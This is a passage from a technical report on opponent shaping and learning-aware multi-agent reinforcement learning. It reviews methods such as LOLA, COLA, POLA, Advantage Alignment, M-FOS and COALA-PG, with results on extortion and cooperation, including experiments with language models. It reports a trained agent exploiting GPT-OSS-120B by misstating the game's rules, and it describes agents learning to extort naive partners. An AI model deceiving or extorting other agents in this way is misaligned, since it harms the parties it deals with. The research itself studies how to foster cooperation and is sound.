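A look-ahead rate of 0.1 accurately predicts B's next step, but in this example the rate has to exceed one third before B settles on full cooperation. B's cooperation benefits A for many rounds of learning, while LOLA counts only the gain from one step. Exaggerating the rate partly makes up for this.

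Just above that level, A reciprocates just enough for B to learn to keep cooperating, and takes most of the gains. This is called *extortion*. So the look-ahead rate affects both whether the agents cooperate and how they divide the benefits. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) found a similar sensitivity in the full iterated prisoner's dilemma, where every algorithm tested learned to defect at a look-ahead rate of 0.03.

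### LOLA's original results

In Foerster and colleagues' iterated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 per round and mutual defection gives each −2. Pairs of LOLA agents trained with exact gradients averaged −1.06 per round over 50 training runs. Their policies matched tit-for-tat with probability 81%, compared with 21% for naive learners. When the agents estimated gradients from play, LOLA's average fell to −1.17 and its probability of matching tit-for-tat fell to 66%.

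Foerster and colleagues also paired different algorithms with each other, which gives the payoffs of a small learning game:

| | Designer 2: naive | Designer 2: LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Designer 1: naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **Designer 1: LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

LOLA is the better choice whatever the other designer does. In the earlier two-by-two game, a designer needed some confidence that the other would cooperate before choosing the conditional cooperator. A designer choosing LOLA doesn't need that confidence here, because LOLA can teach a naive learner to cooperate at least some of the time. *Meta-Value Learning* (Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville, 2023) later reported more even payoffs when LOLA played a naive learner, with −1.36 for LOLA and −1.38 for the naive learner, but LOLA is still the better choice.

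A designer might try to improve on LOLA with *second-order* LOLA, which assumes that the partner uses ordinary LOLA. Against a LOLA agent, it scored −1.17, worse than ordinary LOLA's −1.04. Foerster and colleagues take this as a sign that two LOLA agents are in equilibrium among gradient-based algorithms. They did not test opponents that search more widely for ways to exploit LOLA, and they expect LOLA to be exploitable by such opponents unless it is itself an equilibrium strategy.

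In the Coin Game, where the agents' policies were neural networks, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. These agents could read each other's network parameters. When each agent instead had to model the other from its observed actions, the share fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% they would get by taking coins regardless of colour.

### When both agents try to shape

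When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. This did little harm in the prisoner's dilemma, but it matters in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Cooijmans and colleagues report that two naive learners average −0.05 each. A LOLA agent gets 0.38 against a naive learner, which gets −0.40. Two LOLA agents crash often enough to average −1.64 each. The designers' choice of algorithm is therefore also a game of Chicken. Each designer wants to be the only one to deploy LOLA, but if both deploy it, both get their worst outcome.

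Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, isolate the problem in a simpler game. Two riders on a tandem face opposite directions and push with forces $x$ and $y$. Each wants the forces to balance but would rather pedal forwards, so they try to minimise the losses

$$L^1=(x+y)^2-2x,\qquad L^2=(x+y)^2-2y.$$

Neither rider has a reason to change its force when $x+y=1$, and the two losses then add up to zero. LOLA agents don't stay there. Each pushes harder on the assumption that the other will give way, until

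$$x+y=\frac{1-2\eta}{1-4\eta}.$$

With $\eta=0.1$ the forces add up to 4/3, and the riders lose 4/9 each on average. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". (They use the version of LOLA that keeps the omitted term.)

Their remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping, combines LOLA with an older method that they name LookAhead. A LookAhead agent anticipates its partner's step but makes no attempt to influence it. It never leaves an equilibrium like the one in the tandem game, but it mostly defects in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Stable Opponent Shaping adds a fraction $p$ of LOLA's shaping term to the LookAhead update and recalculates $p$ at every step:

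- If the shaping term pulls against the LookAhead update, $p$ shrinks until the combined update points broadly the same way as LookAhead.
- If the naive gradients are already small, which means that the agents are close to an equilibrium, $p$ shrinks with the square of their size.

Letcher and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, agents that start near a stable equilibrium converge to it. In 300 runs, their algorithm matched LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma and reduced the average loss in the tandem game to zero. The convergence guarantee also applies to bad equilibria. For the prisoner's dilemma, they set the threshold for "small" gradients low so that shaping would not switch off near a poor equilibrium.

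### Making the agents' assumptions consistent

Stable Opponent Shaping limits the damage from the false assumption but does not correct it. One way to correct it is to extend second-order LOLA to a third order, which assumes a second-order partner, and so on. Willi and colleagues prove that if this sequence converges, in a suitable sense, its limit is *consistent*, meaning that each agent correctly predicts the other's update. But the sequence may not converge. In the tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, the predicted updates roughly double with each order, without limit.

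COLA, short for Consistent LOLA, skips the sequence and looks directly for a pair of update functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ that satisfy

$$f_1=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+f_2),\qquad f_2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1+f_1,\theta^2).$$

Two neural networks represent the functions. They are trained on many sampled pairs of policies to reduce the gap between the two sides of each equation. The agents then use the networks to update their policies.

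Willi and colleagues disprove many researchers' suspicion that inconsistency caused LOLA's arrogance. In the tandem game, no consistent pair of linear update functions preserves more than one of the infinitely many stable equilibria, whatever the look-ahead rate. Two agents that forecast each other perfectly can therefore still push each other into a worse outcome. Willi and colleagues also refute a published claim that an existing algorithm, competitive gradient descent, gives the limit of higher-order LOLA. It corresponds instead to higher-order LookAhead, which does not shape the other agent's learning.

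Consistency makes learning more stable. In a simple game of pure conflict, LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping diverge whenever the look-ahead rate exceeds 1, while every consistent pair of linear updates converges at any rate. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, at a look-ahead rate of 1, COLA learned a noisier version of tit-for-tat with a nearly optimal total payoff. In an ultimatum game, one player offers to split $10 either 5–5 or 8–2, and the other can reject the unequal split and leave both with nothing. COLA was the only method tested that reliably found the fair outcome at a high look-ahead rate.

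More than one pair of update functions can be consistent, so two designers who train COLA separately could end up with functions that don't match, although separate runs in the experiments found similar solutions. Cooijmans and colleagues point out that these methods also leave each agent's own future learning out of the forecast. Their alternative evaluates a pair of policies by the rewards over a series of later updates.

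### One policy, many sets of parameters

LOLA measures a learning step by how far it moves the policy's parameters, but many sets of parameters can produce the same behaviour. Suppose B's program in the reciprocity example stores a number $z$ and cooperates at rate $y=z/2$. B can behave as before, but a naive step in $z$ changes $y$ only a quarter as much. A's correction at $r=0$ falls from $4\eta$ to $\eta$, and the look-ahead rate A needs rises from 0.125 to 0.5.

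In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022) show that the choice of policy parameters can determine which equilibrium LOLA reaches. With the usual five parameters for a memory-one policy, a well-tuned LOLA always found tit-for-tat in their iterated prisoner's dilemma. When they rewrote the five parameters as combinations of one another, LOLA never found tit-for-tat, although the same policies were still possible. LOLA also failed with neural networks when the reward for cooperating was low.

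This is a particular problem for an agent that has to infer its partner's policy from the partner's actions. Two models can predict those actions equally well and still lead to different LOLA updates, so even a perfect model of the partner's behaviour does not determine which update the agent should make.

Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, POLA, measures the size of a step by how much behaviour changes. In its ideal form, the agent chooses the new policy $\pi_1'$ that maximises

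$$V^1\big(\pi_1',\,\pi_2'(\pi_1')\big)-\beta_{\text{out}}\,D(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_1'),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the action probabilities of the old and new policies, and $\beta_{\text{out}}$ sets how heavily a large change counts against the new policy. The partner's anticipated response $\pi_2'(\pi_1')$ solves the same kind of problem with the partner's own reward and its own penalty. Parameters do not appear anywhere except through the behaviour they produce. Zhao and colleagues prove that equivalent policies therefore lead to equivalent updates, provided that each maximisation has a single solution.

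Solving these problems exactly is usually impractical, so the working versions approximate the solutions with repeated gradient steps. These versions are only approximately independent of the parameters, but they learned tit-for-tat with both tables and neural networks, and usually with the rewritten parameters too. Zhao and colleagues then gave the agents recurrent networks, which can respond to the entire history of play, and used payoffs a third of those in this report's first table. POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and defected against a partner that always defected, while LOLA agents often learned to defect against each other. POLA agents also cooperated more than LOLA agents in the Coin Game. Inferring the partner's policy from its actions made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma and slightly lowered cooperation in the Coin Game.

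POLA requires more computation than LOLA because each update can involve many simulated games. The simulations also need an accurate model of the environment, which was available in the experiments.

### Shaping without second derivatives

LOLA's correction contains a second derivative that pairs every parameter of one agent with every parameter of the other. Piche and colleagues note that the computation required grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules LOLA out for large language models.

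Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. Instead of forecasting the partner's parameters, they assume that the partner learns to maximise its own reward and that it chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's long-run value to the partner. An agent can then make its partner more likely to take a helpful action by making what follows that action better for the partner.

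The algorithm works with *advantages*. An action's advantage $A^i_t$ is how much better agent $i$ can expect to do after the moves at time $t$ than it usually does from that state. Where ordinary policy gradient uses the agent's own advantage, Advantage Alignment uses

$$A^*_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t.$$

The sum in brackets records how well things have recently gone for the agent, with more weight on recent rounds. It multiplies the partner's current advantage, so its sign determines whether the agent learns to help or to hurt its partner:

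| | Action helps the partner | Action hurts the partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Recent play went well for the agent** | more likely | less likely |
| **Recent play went badly for the agent** | less likely | more likely |

Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for its partner, with $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, and that of the past rounds, only the most recent counts. If the partner's last move gave the agent an advantage of 1, the combined value of cooperating is $-1+0.9\times0.9\times2=0.62$, so the agent learns to cooperate. If that move instead gave the agent an advantage of −1, the combined value is −2.62 and the agent learns to defect. The agent therefore learns a strategy much like tit-for-tat, as Duque and colleagues' agents did in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

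Duque and colleagues show that LOLA's correction is also a sum of products of the two agents' advantages, under a restrictive assumption about how the policies are parameterised. They prove that Advantage Alignment leaves every Nash equilibrium unchanged, because every action played at an equilibrium has zero advantage. This avoids the tandem problem. But permanent mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the algorithm has to steer the agents away before they reach it.

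The method works in larger environments than the earlier ones. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Duque and colleagues placed five copies of their agent with two agents that over-harvest. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a strong selfish baseline scores 1, their agent scored 1.63 and the best alternative 0.94. They chose the best of ten training runs for this test, so a typical run may score lower.

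Piche and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to a language model with seven billion parameters, Qwen 2.5. In their bargaining game with messages, they measured the following average rewards per round:

| Agent | Against a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent | What the greedy agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on its own reward (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on the sum of rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
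| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Advantage Alignment gives up some of the gains from cooperation in exchange for much better protection against greedy agents. Piche and colleagues also trained new selfish agents against fixed opponents. The selfish agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model set to low reasoning effort, learned to exploit it, sometimes by misstating the rules about whose coins were worth more. The one trained against the Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate.

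Training was not fully reliable. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, as did every run without the alignment term. All three runs with Olmo 3, a model from another family, failed and produced malformed text, though Piche and colleagues had not tuned the settings for it.

### What a designer has to know about the other agent

The methods differ in how much they require a designer to know:

| Method | The other agent's policy | The other agent's rewards | How the other agent learns |
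|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | its parameters, or a model fitted to its actions | needed | one naive step of an assumed size |
| Stable Opponent Shaping | its parameters | needed | as for LOLA |
| COLA | its parameters | needed | it uses the matching COLA update |
| POLA | any model that reproduces its behaviour | needed | it improves its own reward in limited steps |
| Advantage Alignment | only its actions | needed during training | it favours actions that are better for it |

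Every method needs the other agent's rewards, which gives the other designer a reason to misreport them. In the reciprocity example with a look-ahead rate of 0.4, A settles at a reciprocity of 0.75, and B's payoff is 0.5. Suppose B's designer claims that A's cooperation is worth 4 to B instead of 2, while B keeps learning from its true rewards. A then overestimates how strongly B will respond to reciprocity, so A's correction doubles. A's reciprocity rises to 1, which doubles B's payoff to 1 and lowers A's. Overstating the cost of cooperating would not help B, because LOLA's correction depends only on how B's slope changes with $r$.

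Some shaping methods don't need the other agent's rewards or parameters. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) shows that language models can influence each other's learning through interaction alone, both to exploit a partner and to encourage cooperation.

Advantage Alignment needs the other agent's rewards only during training. Piche and colleagues trained their agent against current and earlier versions of itself, so one designer could supply all the rewards. The deployed agent saw only its own observations. But it had stopped learning by then, so any influence it had on a partner that was still learning came from its fixed, reciprocal policy.

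## Training against many learning partners

Instead of exaggerating LOLA's look-ahead rate, a designer can train an agent on its total reward over a long stretch of its partner's learning. Training then consists of *trials*. In each trial the agent meets a new partner, they play $M$ episodes of the base game, and the partner updates its policy after every episode. The agent updates its own network only when the trial ends, and it maximises

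$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{m=1}^{M}V^1(\theta^1_m,\theta^2_m)\right],$$

where $\theta^1_m$ and $\theta^2_m$ are the two policies in episode $m$. The partner's learning algorithm is now part of the environment. Because it stays the same from trial to trial, standard reinforcement learning can handle it, and the agent finds out by trial and error how its behaviour affects what its partner learns. It needs neither second derivatives nor the partner's rewards. An agent that takes its partner's learning into account, by this route or by LOLA's, is *learning-aware*.

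### Extortion

Against a naive learner, extortion is usually the most profitable strategy to learn. The reciprocity example shows why. If A offers no unconditional cooperation ($q=0$), A gets $(2-r)y$ and B gets $(2r-1)y$, where $r$ is A's reciprocity and $y$ is B's cooperation rate. As $r$ falls toward the threshold of 0.5, B keeps less of the gain from cooperating. At $r=5/7$, A gets three times as much as B at any cooperation rate. If B cooperates fully, A gets 1.29 and B gets 0.43.

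William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 that such policies exist in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where they are known as *zero-determinant extortion*. An extorter with factor $\chi$ always earns $\chi$ times what its partner earns, counting from the payoff for mutual defection. With the payoffs from this report's first table, one way to achieve this is never to cooperate after the partner has defected, and to cooperate with probability

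$$\frac{\chi+2}{2\chi+1}$$

after the partner has cooperated. For $\chi=1$ this is tit-for-tat, and for $\chi=3$ the probability is 5/7.

How hard A should press depends on how long it can wait. If B starts at $y=0.5$ and takes naive steps of 0.1 while A keeps its reciprocity fixed, the arithmetic gives:

| A's reciprocity | A's average over 20 updates | A's average over 100 updates | A's final payoff | B's final payoff |
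|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 1.11 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 1.32 | 1.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

A harsher extorter takes a larger share but gives B a weaker reason to learn, so B takes longer to start cooperating fully. Of these values, 0.7 is best for A over 20 updates and 0.6 is best over 100. If A counted only one update, it would do best not to reciprocate at all.

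A can do more damage by changing its policy during the trial, because B adjusts to the policy A has just used and A can then switch to another. Once B cooperates fully, A can stop reciprocating for one episode, which gives A 2 and B −1. B's next learning step lowers its cooperation to 0.9. A then reciprocates fully for one episode, both get 0.9, and B returns to full cooperation. Repeating this cycle gives A 1.45 on average and B −0.05, which leaves B worse off than under mutual defection. A fixed extortionate policy can't do this once B has learned its best response.

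### Two early methods

In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) trained the first agents that learned extortion in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Their method, M-FOS, treats a trial as a game in which each move is a policy for the next episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, a network reads both players' current policies and outputs the five probabilities that make up its player's next policy. The payoffs were −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 for exploiting a partner who gets −3. Over 100 updates of a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the learner averaged −2.14. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then kept switching between an extortionate policy and plain defection, much as A does in the example above. Switching no longer helped when the partner always played its best response to M-FOS's next policy. Against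 that partner, M-FOS settled on something close to zero-determinant extortion and averaged −0.71.

M-FOS also exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, when Lu and colleagues optimised its network with a genetic algorithm. When they used a standard reinforcement learning method instead, the two agents nearly cooperated, scoring about −1.03 and −1.02.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) simplified M-FOS into a single recurrent network called SHAPER. Its memory carries over between episodes and resets only after the trial. The memory therefore holds both the moves of the current game, which the agent needs for reciprocating, and traces of how the partner has changed, which it needs for shaping its partner. In a finite prisoner's dilemma where mutual defection paid −2, SHAPER averaged −0.1 and its naive partner −2.8.

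The naive partner benefited in a larger game, where two agents moved around a grid collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins. The mix of coins each agent had collected set its chance of cooperating when they met. SHAPER earned a reward of 22.44 per episode and its naive partner earned 21.49, while two naive learners trained together earned 5.56 each. SHAPER collected most of the defect coins early on, so its partner mainly found cooperate coins and learned to value them.

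Khan and colleagues also found a flaw in the Coin Game as a test of shaping. An experienced agent can take all the coins before a beginner reaches any, so the beginner learns nothing. The experienced agent then scores well without shaping the beginner's learning.

### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues found that two agents that had learned to extort naive learners became cooperative when they trained against each other.

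This happens because learning-aware agents update only between trials, so when two of them meet, neither sees the other change during the trial. In the exact version of the game, where Meulemans and colleagues calculate the expected rewards, each agent's gradient against the other is the naive gradient. Two extorters therefore learn naively against each other, and a naive learner facing an extorter learns to cooperate. Two extorters with $r=5/7$ and no forgiveness initially do badly, because cooperation between them dies out and both end up with payoffs near 0. But each faces a partner whose reciprocity is above the threshold of 0.5 that Wolfe and Plotkin derive, so each gains by cooperating more.

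The same fact explains why learning-aware agents can't do without naive partners. If a group contains only learning-aware agents, all of them follow naive gradients, and from ordinary starting policies these lead to defection. Across 32 runs, groups of learning-aware agents alone failed to escape mutual defection, while mixed groups learned to cooperate. The two kinds of partner exert different pressures:

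- Against naive partners, rewarding cooperation pays off later in the trial. This pulls an agent away from defection and towards extortion.
- Against other learning-aware agents, holding back cooperation costs reward straight away. This pulls an agent away from extortion and towards full cooperation.

Mutual defection is not an equilibrium in the mixed group, because an agent that always defects could gain by occasionally rewarding naive partners for cooperating. Agents that started by almost always defecting learned to cooperate. Strict tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium either, because an agent can teach naive partners faster with a slightly different policy. The agents that moved away from tit-for-tat still cooperated fully with each other.

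Naive partners probably also help sustain cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin found that naive gradients alone make agents near tit-for-tat too forgiving. However, an agent that still has to teach naive partners has a reason to stay reciprocal.

Meulemans and colleagues also use the mechanism to explain LOLA. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from its partner's actual policy, so with few simulated steps it combines both pressures. With 20 steps, two LOLA agents tried to extort each other and both got low rewards.

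### Crediting an action for what the partner learns

Outside small games, an agent has to estimate its gradient from play, and this is harder than it looks. A naive learner usually updates on a batch of $B$ games played in parallel. One action therefore has only a small effect on the update, but the update then affects all $B$ games. Meulemans and colleagues derive a policy gradient that accounts for this, which they call COALA-PG:

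$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{l}\nabla\log\pi(a_l^b\mid h_l^b)\left(\frac{1}{B}R^{b}_{\text{now}}+\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b'=1}^{B}R^{b'}_{\text{later}}\right)\right].$$

Here $a_l^b$ is the agent's action at time $l$ in game $b$, and $h_l^b$ is everything it has observed in that game since the trial began. $R^b_{\text{now}}$ is the remaining reward in the current episode of game $b$, and $R^{b'}_{\text{later}}$ is the reward from all later episodes of game $b'$. An action therefore gets credit for rewards from later episodes of every game, including games where the agent did not take that action.

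Suppose $B=16$, and a cooperative move lowers the agent's reward by 1 now but shifts the partner's update so that the agent later earns 0.1 more in each of the 16 games. The bracket equals $-1/16+0.1=0.0375$, so the agent learns to make the move. M-FOS, in the form that Meulemans and colleagues tested, omits the factor $1/B$ on the current reward. Its bracket equals $-1+0.1=-0.9$, so the agent learns to avoid the move. The larger the batch, the more this omission makes the immediate loss outweigh the benefit of shaping.

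Experiments with an iterated prisoner's dilemma support this. Each trial had 20 episodes of 10 rounds, and naive learners updated on batches of 16 games. All agents used the same kind of recurrent network, but naive learners could see only the current episode. COALA-PG agents trained only against naive learners defected little at first, taught their partners to cooperate, and exploited them towards the end of the trial. M-FOS agents defected from the start and earned less.

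For the mixed group, Meulemans and colleagues drew 75% of partners from a pool of naive learners and the rest from other learning-aware agents, without telling the agents which kind they faced. COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners. M-FOS agents ended up defecting, as did agents trained with a standard policy gradient that ignored the other games in the batch. COALA-PG agents also ended up defecting when the naive learners were removed. Lu and colleagues had earlier reached cooperation with M-FOS in a simpler setting, where they could calculate the rewards of an episode exactly.

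COALA-PG also worked in CleanUp-lite, where two players pick apples that grow only while someone keeps a river clean. Each player would rather pick while the other cleans, and can freeze the other for five steps. COALA-PG agents trained against naive learners got those learners to do more of the cleaning. COALA-PG agents trained in a mixed group shared the cleaning more evenly with each other, froze each other less and earned more than agents trained with the other methods.

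### Partners that adapt within a single game

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, show that designers can use this mechanism in the iterated prisoner's dilemma without supplying naive learners, letting them update thousands of times, or running trials long enough for the agent to see them change. Their agents learn *in context*, meaning they adapt to what has happened so far in a game without any change to their network's weights. Such an agent can be shaped within a single game, so it can take the place of the naive learner. It can also do the shaping, through its slower weight updates.

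Each game lasts 100 rounds and uses the payoffs from this report's first table. A learning agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one policy whose five probabilities are drawn at random. The agent isn't told what it is playing against, so it has to work this out from its partner's moves.

Weis and colleagues trained two kinds of agent in this pool. One used advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method that treats the partner as part of the environment. The other used Predictive Policy Improvement, a new method in which a network first learns to predict actions, observations and rewards from 200,000 games between random policies. To choose a move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts its predicted behaviour towards actions with higher simulated rewards. The network then trains on the resulting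 games, and the cycle repeats 30 times.

Over ten runs with different random seeds, both kinds of agent converged to cooperation with other learning agents. This cooperation did not come from a general benefit of cooperating in the pool, because most random policies reciprocate too little to make cooperation worthwhile, and the agents mostly defected once they recognised such a partner.

Two changes to the training each led to mutual defection:

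- **Identifying the partner.** At the start of each game, the agent received either the fixed policy's probabilities or a signal that it faced another learner.
- **Removing the varied pool.** The agents trained only against another learning agent. For Predictive Policy Improvement, random sequences of moves also replaced the games between random policies in the initial training.

The second result fits the earlier evidence on naive pairs. The first is more surprising, because extra information usually helps an agent. The likely reason is that an agent that knows it faces a learner can treat learners as a separate case. It then doesn't need to test its partner and adapt, so its partner has no adaptation to exploit, and the pair trains like two naive learners. Designers who label the other side's agent during training could therefore undermine the cooperation they want.

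### Testing the mechanism step by step

Cooperation in the mixed pool could have had another cause, so Weis and colleagues used Predictive Policy Improvement to test each step in the proposed causal chain separately.

1. **Variety teaches adaptation.** They trained an agent only against random fixed policies and then tested it against particular ones. It identified each policy and moved to the best response within the game.
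2. **Adaptation invites extortion.** They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to push the frozen one into unfair cooperation and took the larger share of the reward, about 0.9 per round.
3. **Mutual extortion produces cooperation.** They trained two of these extorters against each other. Within each game, each extorter drew more cooperation from the other, and the weight updates then reinforced this.

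Snapshots from early training in the full mixed pool show a similar pattern. Learning agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more as the game went on.

The chain was less reliable with A2C. The extorter earned more, about 1.25 per round, but its strategy was irregular and looked tailored to one opponent's weaknesses. Pairs of A2C extorters at first moved towards cooperation, but with some random seeds they later collapsed into defection. A2C agents did cooperate in the full mixed pool, which suggests that continued contact with varied partners stabilises what the extorters learn from each other. The evidence is also limited to one game with two moves, where random policies cover the possible behaviours well. In a more complex game, most random policies would be incompetent, and a designer would need another source of variety.

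Variety among learning partners can also help without extortion, since varied learning rates were enough to bring Wolfe and Plotkin's population of naive learners to cooperation.

### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* adapts M-FOS and SHAPER to language models. Its algorithm, ShapeLLM, replaces SHAPER's recurrent memory with text. The shaper's prompt contains the last pair of moves and a count of each outcome so far in the trial. Both players are copies of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and each answers with a single token that stands for a move. A trial has five episodes of 20 rounds. The shaper's opponent, a naive learner, updates after every episode, while the shaper updates only after the trial.

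After training, each pair played 100 games. The average payoffs per round were as follows, with the baseline giving the result for two naive models:

| Game | Payoffs | Baseline | Shaper | Its naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 4 and 0 for exploitation | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | 1 for the winner, −1 for the loser | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
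| Chicken | 2 each for swerving, 3 and 1 if one goes straight, −5 each for a crash | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Cooperative prisoner's dilemma | as above, but the shaper gets 6 for mutual cooperation | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |
| Stag hunt | 4 each for stag, 1 each for hare, 3 and 0 if only one hunts hare | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper almost always defected while its partner kept cooperating, which goes beyond extortion. An extorter has to leave its partner a payoff of at least 1, which the partner could get by defecting, and this limits the extorter to about 3.67. The partner may have kept cooperating because a model whose choices have become nearly deterministic rarely tries the other move, and so gets little evidence that defecting would give it a higher payoff.

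In the stag hunt, shaping helped both players. Both want to hunt stag together, but 90% of the naive pairs settled on hare because a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma required changing the shaper's own reward so that mutual cooperation was worth 6 to it instead of 3. Measured in the original payoffs, each player then received close to 3. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs did not work, because cooperating became the shaper's best move even against a defector, and its partner learned to exploit it.

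Extra information alone did not explain the shaper's advantage. When one of two naive models also received counts of past outcomes within the episode, the prisoner's dilemma still ended in mutual defection. The shaper earned between 3.95 and 3.99 in that game whether its partner initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The experiments used only one small model and games with two moves, so they don't show whether larger models, or models that can talk to each other, are easier or harder to shape.

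### What happens to a designer who fields a naive agent

One objection to these methods is that they teach agents to exploit others on the way to cooperation. After training in Meulemans and colleagues' mixed group, agents cooperate with others like themselves but still extort naive learners, because the training rewards both.

Lu and colleagues' results for the prisoner's dilemma show what this does to the game between designers:

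| | Designer 2: naive | Designer 2: M-FOS |
|---|---|---|
| **Designer 1: naive** | −1.98, −1.98 | −2.14, −0.51 |
| **Designer 1: M-FOS** | −0.51, −2.14 | −1.01, −1.01 |

In the table, M-FOS is the better choice whatever the other designer does, and if both choose it they get almost the full benefit of cooperation. The threat of exploitation makes the naive algorithm unattractive, much as punishment does for L-TFT. But the table overstates the case for M-FOS, because its entries come from differently trained agents, and a designer has to deploy one agent without knowing which partner it will meet. The agents that cooperated had started out against naive learners, which M-FOS partners gradually replaced, so that they ended up training with each other. The agent that exploited the naive learner had trained against naive learners.

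Shapers that have not trained together can also do badly. Khan and colleagues trained SHAPER and M-FOS separately against naive learners in the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, then played them against each other. SHAPER earned 7.32 and M-FOS 5.08, while each earned about 16 against another agent of its own type.

Being shaped can benefit the naive agent's designer. An extorted learner gets more than it would from mutual defection, and the naive learners in the grid game and the stag hunt gained a great deal. Naive agents lost when the shaper could keep changing its policy faster than they adapted, or when they stopped trying alternatives. A naive agent can then earn less than constant defection would guarantee.

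A naive learner can still be exploited after it stops learning. Khan and colleagues had naive learners stop updating after two episodes of a trial. SHAPER detected the change, exploited the learners that had stopped while cooperative, and defected against the rest. Its average payoff was −0.8, and its partners' was −2.0. A fixed policy protects its designer only if it reciprocates. Piche and colleagues' Advantage Alignment agents learned reciprocating policies without having naive learners to exploit during training.

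A designer's promise to use a learning-aware method does little to ensure cooperation, because the result also depends on the training population. In Meulemans and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiments, agents trained in an entirely naive population learned only to extort, while agents trained in a population that was three-quarters naive also learned to cooperate with each other. Both groups used the same algorithm and the same network.

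## Testing whether a cooperative learning algorithm holds up

Most of the results so far come from a few pairings, each with its own payoffs and length of play. Before committing to a learning algorithm, a designer also needs to know how it performs against partners its inventors did not choose and whether other designers would want to use it.

Lee and colleagues ran most of the relevant tests on one algorithm, DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping). DUOS is a neural network that learned how to update an agent's policy, whereas researchers derived LOLA's update by hand.

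### How DUOS learned to learn

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a DUOS agent plays matches of 20 rounds with a memory-one policy. After each match, the network receives a summary of how the agent fared in five situations, which are the opening round and the rounds that follow each of the four possible outcomes. The summary gives how often each situation arose, how often the partner then cooperated, and how much reward the agent got. The network also receives the agent's own payoff table, but never the partner's payoffs, policy or learning algorithm. It then outputs a change in the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation.

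A *lifetime* is a series of matches with one partner, and each starts from a random policy. Lee and colleagues trained the network to maximise the agent's reward over lifetimes of 100 matches, with more weight on early matches. They played four lifetimes from the same starting point, adding random noise to the network's outputs, and reinforced changes that led to more reward than in the other three lifetimes. In the first stage of training, play against a copy and play against naive learners each received 40% of the weight. Partners that almost always cooperated and partners that almost always defected received 10% each.

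When two copies of DUOS played each other, each was credited with the average of their two payoffs. Both copies use the same network, so a change to it alters both agents at once, which is not true of two separate learners. A change that makes both copies cooperate raises the reward. Training therefore directly rewarded DUOS for cooperating with itself, so its success in self-play is less surprising than it would be for an algorithm trained without that incentive.

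### Self-play

Self-play shows whether an algorithm can reach cooperation at all. In Lee and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each agent receives 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When one agent exploits the other, the exploiter receives 5 and the other receives 0. Two DUOS agents cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over a lifetime of 50 matches and in 99.8% of the final rounds.

Algorithms that do well against other partners can do badly against copies of themselves. Khan and colleagues tested Good Shepherd, a fixed policy trained to shape naive learners, in their grid version of the prisoner's dilemma. It earned a reward of about 20 per episode against SHAPER but nothing against a copy of itself.

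Passing the test is weak evidence of how an algorithm will behave with other partners. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with language models that did not learn during play. When they answered without reasoning first, the larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with each other. When any of them played an eight-billion-parameter model, which usually defected, both ended up defecting.

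### Copies from separate training runs
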